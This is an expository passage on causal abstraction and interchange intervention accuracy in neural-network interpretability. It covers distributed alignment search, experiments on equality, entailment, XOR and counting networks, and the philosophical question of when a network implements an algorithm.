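Constructive abstraction either holds or fails, and a single bad swap is enough to make it fail. Trained networks rarely match an algorithm that perfectly, so researchers count how often the swaps work. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. For n inputs and one source at a time, the formula is

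IIA = (1/n²) Σ_b Σ_s [N(b, s) = M(b, s)]

Here b is the base, s is the source, N(b, s) is the network's answer after the swap, and M(b, s) is the algorithm's answer after the corresponding swap. The square brackets equal 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. With k sources, the sum runs over every combination of a base and k sources, and the divisor becomes nᵏ⁺¹. If every source is the same as its base, the swaps change nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy.

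The AND network has four possible inputs, so there are sixteen pairs of base and source. If a researcher swaps the neuron h₁, the network agrees with the algorithm on every pair except the one worked through above. The IIA is therefore 15/16, or about 94%, even though this alignment mixes up the two input variables. Swapping the coordinate u₁ instead gives an IIA of 100%.

The 94% is less impressive than it looks, because the algorithm predicts "false" for twelve of the sixteen swaps, and a network that always answered "false" would score 75%. For the equality task, researchers can balance the swaps so that half of the predicted answers are "true", and then guessing scores 50%. An IIA is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the predicted answers are "true".

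Because IIA is an average, it also depends on which inputs the researcher uses. The thirteen-neuron network matches the algorithm perfectly on objects that are 0 or 1. If objects can be any number, it has the same flaw as the tutorial's network, but the errors start when one difference is more than 199 times the other instead of about two million times. If a test set contains few such cases, they hardly lower the IIA. Geiger and colleagues note that Beckers and others proposed a stricter measure, which takes the largest discrepancy over all interventions instead of an average. Under that measure, one failure in sixteen would determine the result. The average is more useful for finding out whether an algorithm describes most of what a network does, and the maximum is better when a rare exception could have serious consequences.

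IIA compares only final answers, whereas the formula for constructive abstraction compares every variable. Geiger and colleagues treat IIA as one of a family of measures for which researchers choose what to compare, which interventions to sample and how to summarise the results.

### Implementing an algorithm after re-description

The AND example suggests that grouping neurons is too narrow a test of implementation. In the 2025 account by Geiger and colleagues, a researcher therefore first re-describes the network's state with a reversible function, called a translation, and then groups the new coordinates as before. A system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some admissible translation of the system. Geiger and colleagues call this "abstraction-under-translation". If the only admissible translation leaves the neurons as they are, the account reduces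 to constructive abstraction.

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues give two conditions that interventions on the new coordinates must meet to behave like ordinary interventions. Changing two different variables must have the same result in either order, and changing one variable twice must have the same result as making only the second change. Setting u₁ to 1 meets both conditions. An operation that flips a truth value fails the second, because flipping it twice restores the original value. The conditions ensure that setting R₁ does not disturb R₂, as the algorithm requires.

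For a trained equality network, a rotation is enough to translate between the network and the algorithm, whereas an earlier search for groups of neurons, without rotation, found no good match. Other networks may need something more complicated. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that use a vector's direction to store each symbol's identity and the vector's size to store the symbol's position in the sequence. No rotation can separate the two, so a definition that allowed only rotations would miss this structure.

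A more permissive definition can count a circuit as implementing an algorithm even when the circuit computes the answer another way. In the same paper's circuit, one unit, d₁, computes w = x but is unused, and a second unit, d₂, computes the complete answer directly. Consider a translation that keeps d₁ as R₁ and defines R₂ as the truth value of d₁ = d₂. Since d₂ represents whether w = x agrees with y = z, comparing it with d₁ recovers y = z. The translation is reversible, and it turns the circuit into the two-relations algorithm.

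Setting R₁ to true requires fixing d₁ at true and also rewiring d₂ so that it computes only y = z. This is a stranger intervention than swapping a value, but the circuit then responds exactly as the algorithm does. So whether the circuit implements the algorithm depends entirely on whether this way of translating the intervention is admissible.

Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that the circuit implements the algorithm. They propose a minimal notion of implementation that allows any translation, even though Sutter and colleagues have proved that, under mild assumptions, unrestricted translations fit any algorithm to any network that solves the task. They think the intuition that the circuit "doesn't really" implement the algorithm is about what makes a good explanation. A description can give someone perfect control over a system's answers and still be useless for predicting its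 responses to unfamiliar inputs.

This separates two questions that are easy to confuse, but it leaves the word "implements" with very little meaning. People who ask whether a trained network compares two relations want an answer that could have been no. A claim of implementation can give them one only if it restricts the translations allowed, for example with the phrase "under a rotation".

### What the account adds to Chalmers's

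An early proposal in philosophy was that a physical system implements a computation if someone can map the system's states to the computation's states so that the two sequences match. Critics objected that this is far too easy to satisfy, since almost any object passes through a series of states that someone could label as the steps of a computation.

In the 1990s the philosopher David Chalmers gave an influential reply. He described computations as automata whose overall state has several components. To implement such an automaton, a system must have parts that correspond to the components, and the causal relations between the parts must have the same structure as the automaton's rules. Labeling the states the system passes through is then not enough, because the system must also be one that would respond correctly in situations that never arise.

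Geiger and colleagues see their account as being in the spirit of this one. They replace the loose idea of "the same causal structure" with the formula above, which specifies interventions on both sides and which researchers can test on a running network. Their account covers any algorithm that can be written as a causal model, including a circuit, a program or a Turing machine, not only Chalmers's automata.

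The largest change from Chalmers's account is in what counts as a part. Chalmers can naturally be read as requiring each component to belong to its own piece of the system. In the rotated AND network, V₁ and V₂ correspond to two directions across the same pair of neurons. Allowing this lets the account apply to trained networks, which seldom reserve a neuron for each variable. It also weakens the constraint that Chalmers's reply mainly relied on, because there are vastly more ways to choose directions than pieces. Naming the class of admissible translations makes this weakness explicit but does not determine which translations the class should include.

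The account relates one causal model to another. Scientists would have to find a causal model of a brain before asking which algorithm it implements, and they could get that model wrong. For an artificial network, the weights and operations already provide the model.

### From causal role to meaning

A matching causal role also partly explains how a hidden state could mean "same". Geiger and colleagues adopt three criteria for a state to represent a property in a task: the state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to do the task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. In the thirteen-neuron network, h₁ and h₂ carry information about whether w and x match, and the answer depends on them. If someone sets them to (1, 0) while w and x are both 1, they represent a matching pair as different, and the network gives the wrong answer.

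The criterion about error is hard to apply to trained networks. Suppose a network follows the two-relations algorithm except that it treats one non-matching pair as the same. The network seems to misrepresent that pair, but a second algorithm, identical except for an exception that covers the pair, fits the network perfectly, and by that algorithm the network has made no mistake. To call the state an error, a researcher has to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits less well. Geiger and colleagues suggest that simpler algorithms may predict more, or that a wider system may treat the response as something to correct. Neither reason follows from causal abstraction itself.

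Some philosophers hold that a system computes only if its states represent something, a view Jerry Fodor put in the slogan "no computation without representation". On that view, a matching causal structure is not enough for a system to compute anything. Geiger and colleagues can accommodate this by admitting only interventions on states that already have suitable content, but that would require an independent account of which states have it.

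A more basic disagreement is whether computational explanation is causal at all. Geiger and colleagues assume it is, and acknowledge that the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, as well as Anna-Mari Rusanen and Otto Lappi, explicitly deny it. If the critics are right, even perfect results from interchange interventions would not computationally explain how a network judges two pairs. They would still show that part of the network's state controls its answers as R₁ controls the algorithm's, which no test of its unaltered answers could show.

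## Looking for the equality algorithm inside a trained network

In the thirteen-neuron network, a person put the relation between w and x into two neurons. In a trained network, nobody knows where to look, and Geiger and colleagues remark in *Causal Abstraction* that the weights of a network trained on the hierarchical task give no insight into whether it implements the two-relations algorithm. Testing groups of neurons one at a time quickly becomes impractical, since there are about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32. It can also miss the right parts, as it did in the rotated AND network, where they were directions across neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method of the 2023 alignment study, uses gradient descent to find such directions.

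### Learning the rotation

DAS keeps a trained network and an algorithm fixed and changes only a rotation R, which turns a hidden layer h into an equally long list of new coordinates, Rh. The researcher decides beforehand which layer to rotate and sets the intervention size k, the number of coordinates given to each of the algorithm's variables.

To find coordinates for R₁, the variable that stores whether w and x match, the search repeats these steps:

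1. Draw a base input and a source input, say (A, A, B, C) and (D, E, F, F).
2. Run the algorithm on the base with R₁ taken from the source. The source's first pair doesn't match and neither does the base's second pair, so the algorithm answers "true". This is the target label.
3. Run the network on both inputs and record the chosen hidden layer each time, as h_b for the base and h_s for the source.
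4. Rotate both layers, overwrite the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotate back.
5. Let the network finish its run from the altered layer, and note the probability it gives to the target label.
6. Adjust R slightly in the direction that raises this probability.

The fourth step amounts to

h′ = h_b + RᵀPR(h_s − h_b)

where P keeps the first k coordinates and sets the rest to zero, and Rᵀ undoes the rotation. The error that gradient descent reduces is −log p(target | h′), added up over many pairs of inputs.

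In the example, the correct answer is "false" for both the base and the source, but the target is "true". A swap that changed nothing would produce "false", and so would one that copied the source's entire layer. The swap works if it copies the relation between the first two objects and leaves the relation between the last two unchanged.

For an algorithm with two variables, each variable gets its own coordinates. Some training examples replace the value of one variable, and others replace both values, taking each from a different source.

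When the search ends, the researcher keeps the best rotation and computes its IIA, which ignores how strongly the network favours the target label. That strength would be a poor guide. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found in *Whose Effect Is It?* that in language models, swapping a part learned this way often changes the output more than swapping the whole state, largely because the training error keeps falling as the effect grows.

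### The scores

Geiger and colleagues trained their three-layer network on 1.92 million examples, after which it made no mistakes on test inputs built from new random vectors. They then ran DAS separately for each candidate algorithm, with 640,000 training swaps. They repeated each search from three random starting points.

The table gives the best IIA of the three runs, measured on the training swaps. Guessing scores 0.50 because half of the target labels were "true".

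| Hidden units per layer | Intervention size | Two relations, layer 1 | Two relations, layer 2 | Two relations, layer 3 | First relation, layer 1 | First object, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| 32 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| 32 | 4 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
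| 32 | 16 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Blocks of whole neurons | | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Whole neurons closest to the learned rotation | | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

The two-relations algorithm fits the first layer perfectly to two decimal places, with 16 hidden units and eight coordinates for each relation. The first-object procedure is close to chance there, and in the later layers it never gets above 0.55.

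The last two rows come from searches over groups of whole neurons. One slid a window of neighbouring neurons along the layer and kept the best position. The other replaced the learned rotation with a similar arrangement in which each coordinate is a single neuron. Neither tried every group, so both could have missed a relation held by, say, the first, fifth and twelfth neurons. The scores of 0.60 and 0.73 are therefore only weak evidence that the relations are spread across neurons. Sutter and colleagues provide somewhat better evidence. They built groups by adding whichever neuron helped most at each step. This search could select scattered neurons, but it still generally did worse than a rotation.

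DAS can also miss good alignments. With 16 hidden units and eight coordinates, it scored 1.00 for the two-relations algorithm but only 0.90 for the first-relation procedure. Some of the swaps behind the 1.00 replaced only the first relation. If both searches ran on the same trained network, the same eight coordinates would have scored close to 1.00 for the first-relation procedure, and the separate search failed to find them. In layer 3, the sliding window scored 0.57 for the first relation and DAS only 0.50, although DAS could reproduce any window with a rotation that reorders the neurons. Gradient descent can settle on a rotation that no small adjustment improves, so a low DAS score is weaker evidence than a high one.

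The high scores are unlikely to come from memorised training swaps, because a rotation of 16 coordinates has only 120 adjustable angles and there were 640,000 training examples. Sutter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with ten random seeds and scored the rotations on swaps that the search had not used. The two-relations algorithm again fitted much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, and the first-object procedure again stayed near 50%.

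### Why the last layer has to fail

No network of this kind could do well in layer 3, whatever it had computed, so the 0.50 there does not show that the network has discarded the two relations by then.

The third layer feeds straight into the output, which is a weighted sum. After a swap, the margin by which "true" beats "false" is therefore

F(source) + G(base)

where F comes from the swapped coordinates and G from all the others. The target depends on whether the source's first pair and the base's second pair show the same relation, which gives four combinations. No sum of this form can get all four right, for the same reason that a network with one hidden layer cannot keep the two pairs in separate hidden units. At most three can come out right, so no rotation of the last hidden layer can score above 75% on balanced swaps.

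The thirteen-neuron network implements the algorithm exactly in its first hidden layer, but its last hidden layer has the same limit. A network has to represent an algorithm's variable in only one place, and it has to represent this variable early enough to make the final comparison afterwards.

The second layer is a fairer test because another ReLU layer follows it. Its scores of 0.51 to 0.67 suggest that the network has already begun to combine the relations, or that it holds them in a form that no rotation can separate. Sutter and colleagues report the substantial drop in the third layer, whereas in the 2023 table most of it has happened by the second. Separately trained networks may simply combine the relations at different depths. (With non-linear alignment maps the drop disappears, but such maps are so flexible that this is hard to interpret.)

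### A stored relation or two stored objects

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because a first layer with 16 units has room for a copy of the whole input. Each object in the smaller network consists of four numbers, so w and x together take up eight, and y and z another eight.

Suppose the first layer only copied the four objects, with w and x in one set of eight coordinates and y and z in the other. Swapping the first set would replace both w and x with the source's objects. The later layers would then compare the new objects with each other, and the answer would change as the two-relations algorithm predicts. IIA would be 1.00 even though the first layer had compared nothing.

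The results from the smaller interventions are better evidence that the layer contains the relation itself. Swapping a single coordinate for each relation gave 0.88, and swapping two gave 0.97, though one or two coordinates are too few to hold a copy of two objects. The thirteen-neuron network shows how one coordinate can be enough. Its later layers use h₁ and h₂ only through their sum, so a rotation that makes (h₁ + h₂)/√2 one of the coordinates puts all the information those layers use about w and x in that coordinate.

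Geiger and colleagues also tested directly for stored objects. They kept the rotation that DAS had learned for the first-relation procedure and trained a second rotation within the coordinates for w = x, using target labels from the first-object procedure. If half of those coordinates held a copy of w, swapping that half would change w but not x. With an intervention size of eight, that half has four coordinates, exactly enough for one object.

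The search found nothing, as interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 0.50 or 0.51 at every setting. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the network has learned to encode an abstract equality relation rather than merely store the objects.

This is good evidence against a plain copy, but weaker evidence for their further claim that the relations are "entirely abstracted" from the objects. Sutter and colleagues ran 1.28 million random inputs through their own trained networks and never found two with the same hidden state. The hidden states therefore keep some information about the particular objects, even when inputs agree on both relations.

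They also measured the distances between hidden states. In the first layer, the closest states from inputs with the same two relations were about 19 times nearer than the closest states from inputs whose relations differed. Among the raw inputs, the factor was only about two. So the network moves inputs that the algorithm treats alike closer together, but doesn't merge them completely. It can still implement the algorithm if the later layers ignore the remaining differences. The hand-set network also keeps the size of the difference between w and x, which the algorithm doesn't use.

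### A language model that keeps the words

The search for stored objects had a very different result in the study's other experiment. Geiger and colleagues further trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word. For example, being in a taxi entails being in a car. Negation reverses the direction, so not being in a car entails not being in a taxi, but someone who is not in a taxi may still be in a car.

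The proposed algorithm stores two truth values. One records whether the first word entails the second, as "taxi" entails "car", and the other records whether the sentences contain a negation. If they do, the algorithm reverses the first value to get its answer.

BERT has twelve layers and represents each position in the text with 768 numbers. Geiger and colleagues searched only the position BERT uses for its final prediction, because a rotation covering every position would have required learning about 15 billion numbers. In the ninth layer, with 256 coordinates for each variable, the algorithm scored an IIA of 1.00. Searches over whole neurons scored far lower. By that measure, the evidence for a stored entailment relation was as strong as the evidence for stored equality.

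Geiger and colleagues then trained a second rotation inside the entailment coordinates to look for the identity of one of the words. It scored between 0.97 and 0.98. The supposed truth value could be separated almost perfectly into two words, and they describe it as a "data structure" that holds both. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so the first test was bound to succeed.

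The equality network raised the same possibility, in the form of a copied input, and here it turned out to be real. Without the second search, both experiments would have seemed to show a stored relation. A high IIA for a relation is therefore hard to interpret until someone has searched the same coordinates for the related objects.

### Searching an untrained network

A search with enough freedom might get the target answers out of any network, even an untrained one. To check this, Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to networks with random weights. These networks scored 50% on the hierarchical task. The input stayed at 16 numbers while the size of the hidden layer varied.

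DAS could not raise IIA above chance when the hidden layer was small, but IIA rose once the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. A hidden unit with random weights responds to an arbitrary mixture of the four objects. Among a great many such units, some combination will happen to shift the output in the right direction when a researcher swaps its values.

The trained equality networks had only 16 or 32 hidden units, so their high scores reflect something they learned in training. Geiger and colleagues conclude more broadly that DAS cannot construct entirely new behaviours from random structure, but their results support this only for layers not much larger than the input. A high IIA in a large network should be compared with that of an untrained network of the same size, and they report no such comparison for BERT.

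### Whether the difference is only one of implementation

Geiger and colleagues conclude that the difference between their equality network and the symbolic algorithm is "one of implementation". They mean that the network carries out the algorithm's steps numerically.

The small intervention sizes and the failed search for stored objects make a good case that this network implements the equality algorithm. Finding the relations in only one layer doesn't weaken that case, since the algorithm needs only one place for each variable. Some of the swaps also replace both relations at once with values from different inputs, so the evidence covers more than changes to one relation at a time.

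However, the case depends on the inputs, which were random vectors. IIA, like accuracy, therefore gives little evidence about nearly identical objects, where a network like the hand-set one can depart from the algorithm. The scoring is also based only on the final answers, so it doesn't measure whether the values of the coordinate for w = x fall into two clearly separate groups.

An average can also hide a pattern in the failures. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained GPT-2 small, another early language model, on a formula built from three comparisons:

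(first and second) or third

DAS found a state that seemed to hold the formula's final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78. Li and colleagues then sorted the inputs by which swaps had succeeded. In one group, the first two comparisons were never both true, so the answer depended on the third alone. In the other group, both were always true. Swaps within a group nearly always worked, and most failures came from swaps between groups. The state tracked the third comparison, which is enough to determine the answer in the first group but not in general. The 0.88 average for a single coordinate in the equality network could come from a similar mixture or from errors scattered at random.

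The conclusion also depends on which algorithms are tested. Geiger and colleagues compared three, one of which is only a less detailed version of another. The two-relations algorithm fit the network better than the first-object procedure did, but an algorithm that nobody proposed could also fit, since one network can fit several.

The result also does not hold for every network that solves the task. The 2020 network has a single hidden layer that feeds straight into the output, so no rotation of that layer could bring the two-relations algorithm above 75%.

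## When several algorithms fit the same network

A network can pass the interchange test for more than one algorithm. With 32 hidden units, the first layer of the equality network scored 0.99 for both the two-relations algorithm and the procedure that stores only w = x. Whether a tie like this matters depends on how the two algorithms are related.

### Coarser versions of one algorithm

This tie is harmless. Leaving out a variable, one of the operations by which Geiger and colleagues turned a network into an algorithm, also turns the two-relations algorithm into the first-relation procedure. With R₂ gone, the last step has to compare y with z itself:

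answer = (R₁ = R₂) becomes answer = (R₁ = (y = z))

Swapping R₁ has the same effect in both, so a network that implements the two-relations algorithm also passes the test for the first-relation procedure.

If we also leave out R₁, only the inputs and the answer remain. This function fits every network that solves the task, so its perfect fit is no evidence about the steps the network takes. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, call such a description the trivial model. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and tested algorithms that store one number, the sum of two, or the total. The algorithm that stores the total scored perfectly in all twelve layers, because swapping in everything relevant from the source always produces the source's answer. The others fit only some layers. Up to layer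 4, each of the three numbers could be swapped separately, but by layer 11 only the total could. So if several nested algorithms fit, the most detailed one is the one worth reporting.

Even the first-object procedure and the two-relations algorithm conflict only when both are meant to describe the same layer. At the network's input, the numbers for w are a copy of w, and swapping them changes the answer exactly as the first-object procedure predicts. A network can represent objects at one layer and relations at the next, and the equality network already represents relations in its first hidden layer.

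### Rivals that both pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for incompatible explanations. They count two explanations as incompatible if both account for the same behaviour by the same method but attribute it to different algorithms, or to the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

The paper's main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. When the objects are single bits, this is the basic equality task with the answers reversed. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for a computer to try every possibility.

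In one search, Méloux and colleagues started with the network's parts. They listed every circuit, meaning a subset of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output, and ran each one with the rest of the network removed. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate by dividing its activations into a "0" range and a "1" range. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent readings.

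A single neuron can fit several logical functions, depending on which activations we count as 1. Suppose that its activation is 0 for the input (0, 0), 0.9 for (0, 1), 1.1 for (1, 0) and 2 for (1, 1), and that we count activations above some threshold as 1 and the rest as 0. The neuron is an OR gate if the threshold is between 0 and 0.9, a copy of the first input if it is between 0.9 and 1.1, and an AND gate if it is between 1.1 and 2.

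The other search began with algorithms. XOR has many formulas, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". Méloux and colleagues tried every way of matching the intermediate gates of two candidates to groups of neurons. They found 159 matches with an IIA of 1, including at least one for each algorithm.

The searches were repeated on networks with two to five neurons in each hidden layer. Among networks for which a search found at least one explanation, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

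These totals overstate the conflict. The circuit interpretations are based only on observed activations, without swaps, and observation is a weak test. The 159 matches did pass the swap tests, but some could be the same algorithm found in two places. If one layer passes a value to the next unchanged, both locations are correct.

Two different algorithms still passed the interchange test perfectly on one network, probably partly because the task was so small. Apart from some added noise, XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong algorithm could fail on only sixteen pairs of base and source inputs. The equality network had to handle an unlimited supply of new objects, and there the test did distinguish between the candidate algorithms. Méloux and colleagues also found fewer explanations when they trained a network on several logic gates at once, up to four, which suggests that fewer algorithms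 fit a network that has more to compute.

Their result does apply directly to one part of the equality task. The last step of the two-relations algorithm compares two truth values, which is XOR with the answer reversed. The DAS experiment treated this comparison as a single operation and did not test how the later layers compute it. Anyone who claimed that the network checks for "both true or both false", rather than ruling out "exactly one true", would face the same ambiguity as in the XOR network.

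Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues ask why anyone should reject a completely different explanation just because it has one more node. They also consider accepting more than one explanation, as physicists do with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which give the same predictions. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict or control the network, but less satisfying if the aim is to find out whether a network and a child solve a task in the same way.

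### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

That last aim may not require anyone to identify the algorithm first. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks share an interpretation, their term for an algorithm described at a chosen level of detail. Their principle is that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The test they build on it has four steps:

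1. Make a variant of each network by altering components that have no effect on how it does the task. The variant should still have the same interpretation.
2. Measure how closely a linear map can turn one network's hidden states into another's, and treat this as the distance between the networks.
3. Score a point for each network whose own variant is at least as close to it as the other network is.
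4. Repeat n times, and call the total number of points s.

The result is a number called congruity:

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the networks share an interpretation, a variant should be no more likely than the other network to be closer to the variant's original. The variant is then closer in about half of the comparisons, so s is about n and congruity is near 1. If the variants are always closer to their originals, s is 2n and congruity is 0.

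To check the test, Sun and Toneva hand-coded six ways of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two count to find duplicates. They made 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between networks with the same interpretation. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

They then compared language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier studies had found that the GPT-2 and Pythia model families use different circuits for this task. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, though two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models.

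The test does not require finding a matching algorithm, which Sun and Toneva consider necessary but not sufficient evidence of implementation. It still requires knowing which components matter. The score also depends on how much the variants differ from their originals, since a barely altered copy will nearly always be closer to its original than a separately trained network is. Researchers could use the test to compare a trained equality network with Geiger's hand-set one. High congruity would be good evidence that the two share a procedure, but low congruity would be harder to interpret, because two networks can carry out the same steps even when no linear map relates their hidden states.

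The value of 0.43 also suggests that whether two procedures count as the same algorithm is partly a matter of degree. Sorting upwards and sorting downwards are different procedures, but they are much more alike than sorting and counting.

### What a 70% match means

Even a single candidate algorithm often fits the network imperfectly. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an algorithm that predicts the outcomes of 70% of swaps is mostly right or completely misleading, and the percentage alone isn't enough to tell.

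An older approach looks for the inputs on which the algorithm fits exactly. For a language task, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* describes sampling 1,000 examples and linking two of them if swaps in both directions have the predicted effect. The part of the task on which the algorithm holds is the largest set of examples that are all linked to one another. The resulting claim is clear, but a single failed swap keeps two examples out of the same set.

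Pîslar and colleagues relax the method by allowing a chosen rate of failure and by assigning different inputs to different algorithms. In the addition network, some inputs might fit "add X and Y first" while others fit an algorithm that stores Z separately. Inputs that fit neither are assigned to the trivial model. Pîslar and colleagues call the share of inputs with a non-trivial algorithm the strength of the hypothesis, and they find that strength falls as the required accuracy rises.

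They also trained GPT-2 small to evaluate short logical expressions, with 64 possible inputs. In one comparison, no single algorithm fit more than half of the inputs exactly, but a combination of algorithms fit 75%. Another combination reached 88%. When they required only 80% accuracy, every algorithm they tested covered all 64 inputs. An IIA of 0.8 on this task would therefore be no reason to prefer one of them over another.

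Combining algorithms shows on which inputs a hypothesis holds, but it also makes a good fit easier to get. The procedure groups inputs by which swaps worked and gives no rule for assigning a new input to a group. A group containing a single input would fit any algorithm that solves the task. The result is most convincing if the groups are large and the inputs in each group share a feature that a researcher can state and then test on other inputs.

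### A mistake or a different algorithm

A network may also depart from an algorithm on a single pair. Suppose there are ten objects, and a network follows the two-relations algorithm except that it treats y and z as matching when y is C and z is D. If all 100 ordered pairs are equally common, swaps of R₁ fail on the 1% of base inputs that contain this pair, so IIA is 0.99. A patched algorithm, which adds "or y is C and z is D" to the rule for R₂, has an IIA of 1.00.

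The network's state for C and D is correct under the patched algorithm, so calling it a mistake means preferring the simpler algorithm even though it fits the network less well. Geiger and colleagues give two reasons for this preference, but both have limits here.

One reason is that a wider system may correct the error. During training, an equality network is part of such a system, because gradient descent adjusts the weights when the network's answer doesn't match the label. After training, only the people using the network have a standard by which C and D are a mistake.

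The other reason is that simpler algorithms may predict more. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that people and neural networks tend to learn compact solutions, so a compact algorithm would be a sensible guess about unobserved cases. But simplicity can't be the only criterion, since the bare function is even simpler. And for C and D themselves, the patched algorithm predicts better.

The best argument against the patch is that it records an error without explaining it. If the network confuses C and D because their codes are nearly identical, it will probably confuse other near-identical pairs too, and neither algorithm predicts this. A more detailed account, in which the network computes the size of a difference and treats very small differences as zero, would predict all of these errors. It would also explain why the simpler two-relations algorithm is a good approximation for ordinary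 objects, and where it fails. If the error has no such pattern, the choice between calling it "a mistake" and "an exception" depends much more on the purpose of the explanation.

### Networks that count

Networks that learn to match quantities are a good test of these distinctions. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) adapted a task that psychologists had given to people whose language has no number words. The network received between 1 and 20 object symbols, then a signal, and had to produce the same number of response symbols and stop. Training left out the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17. No symbol stood for a number, so the network had to develop any representation of quantity itself.

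One candidate algorithm, Up-Down, keeps a single count. It adds one for each object, subtracts one for each response and stops at zero. Another, Up-Up, counts objects and responses separately and stops when the two totals are equal. Both also store which phase the task is in.

Grant and colleagues used DAS to look for these variables. Suppose a network has processed two objects, and a swap replaces its count with the count from a run with only one. If two more objects follow, the network should produce three responses instead of four. A swap succeeds only if every later response and the stopping point are correct, so guessing scores far below 50%.

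The table gives the scores for two kinds of recurrent network, the GRU and the LSTM. In one version of the task, objects and responses have different symbols, and in the other they share one.

| Network and symbols | Up-Down count, rotation | Up-Up object count, rotation | Up-Down count, linear map | Up-Up object count, linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, different | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
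| GRU, shared | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| LSTM, different | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| LSTM, shared | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

With different symbols and a rotation, Up-Down clearly fits better. Giving objects and responses the same symbol alone ruined the fit for the GRU, although the network still solved the task.

Up-Down is a coarser version of Up-Up, although Grant and colleagues describe the two algorithms as conceptually distinct. Subtracting the responses from the objects turns Up-Up's two totals into Up-Down's single count, so five objects and two responses become the same state as four and one. A network that kept both totals would therefore also pass the test for the single count. The evidence against Up-Up is its own low score, which depends on the alignment map. A rotation keeps the directions for different variables at right angles, but both algorithms scored above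 0.9 with a general linear map, which can let those directions overlap.

Some algorithms did not fit even with linear maps. One that moves along a fixed interval in steps of adjustable size reached only 72.2% for one GRU and 89.4% for another. If the map is unrestricted, however, a theorem guarantees a fit for almost any algorithm. The claim that a network keeps one count rather than two therefore has to specify which maps are allowed.

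Transformers solved the task differently. The count scored only 0.11 to 0.13 in two-layer transformers. When Grant and colleagues replaced the entire latest hidden state after the first layer with one from another sequence, a transformer still behaved as it would have without the swap about 96% of the time, so it was not keeping a running total there. The better-fitting algorithm gives each object a value of +1 and each response −1, then adds up the whole sequence again at every step. Grant and colleagues also prove that a transformer can update a running total only once per layer, so two layers are too few for long sequences. Both kinds of network had over 99% accuracy, and their answers would not have revealed the difference.

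Even the recurrent networks' count was not quite like a variable in a computer program, because swaps failed more often when the numbers were large or far apart. Grant and colleagues call such variables "graded" or "symbol-like" and note that people's number judgments also depend on size and distance. Part of the effect may come from uneven training data. A sequence of 20 objects passes through every smaller count, so both the networks and the DAS search had more examples of small numbers.

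The evidence on how the count develops is mixed. In *Symbolic Variables in Distributed Networks that Count*, Grant, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that alignment in small GRUs began to improve slightly before accuracy did. Alignment kept varying after the networks had mastered the task, and often stayed below 100%. They take this as a sign that symbols in such networks exist on a continuum. In the 2025 paper, which tested GRUs of several sizes, accuracy and alignment rose at about the same time and changed relatively little afterwards. Larger networks tended to align better. Some of the variation in the 2024 results could also come from DAS, which can miss a good rotation at one stage of training and find it at another. It still seems safe to say that a network can answer perfectly without a perfectly discrete count, and that its count can keep changing after its accuracy levels off.

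### Implementing an algorithm by degree

In their alignment study, Geiger and colleagues call an algorithm with an IIA of α an "α-on-average" abstraction of the network. This is precise, but very different networks can have the same α. One might follow the algorithm exactly on 95% of inputs and do something else on the rest. Another might follow it loosely on all inputs, so that any swap has a 5% chance of failing. The first network implements the algorithm on a limited range of inputs, which would be useful to identify. For the second, the algorithm is an idealisation, and explaining the failures requires a more detailed account of the hidden states.

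The counting GRUs are closer to the second, with errors that grow as the numbers do. It is reasonable to say that they implement Up-Down fairly accurately for small quantities and more roughly for large ones. This description includes the growing error, which an unqualified claim would hide, while still reflecting that Up-Down predicts their behaviour under a rotation much better than Up-Up does.

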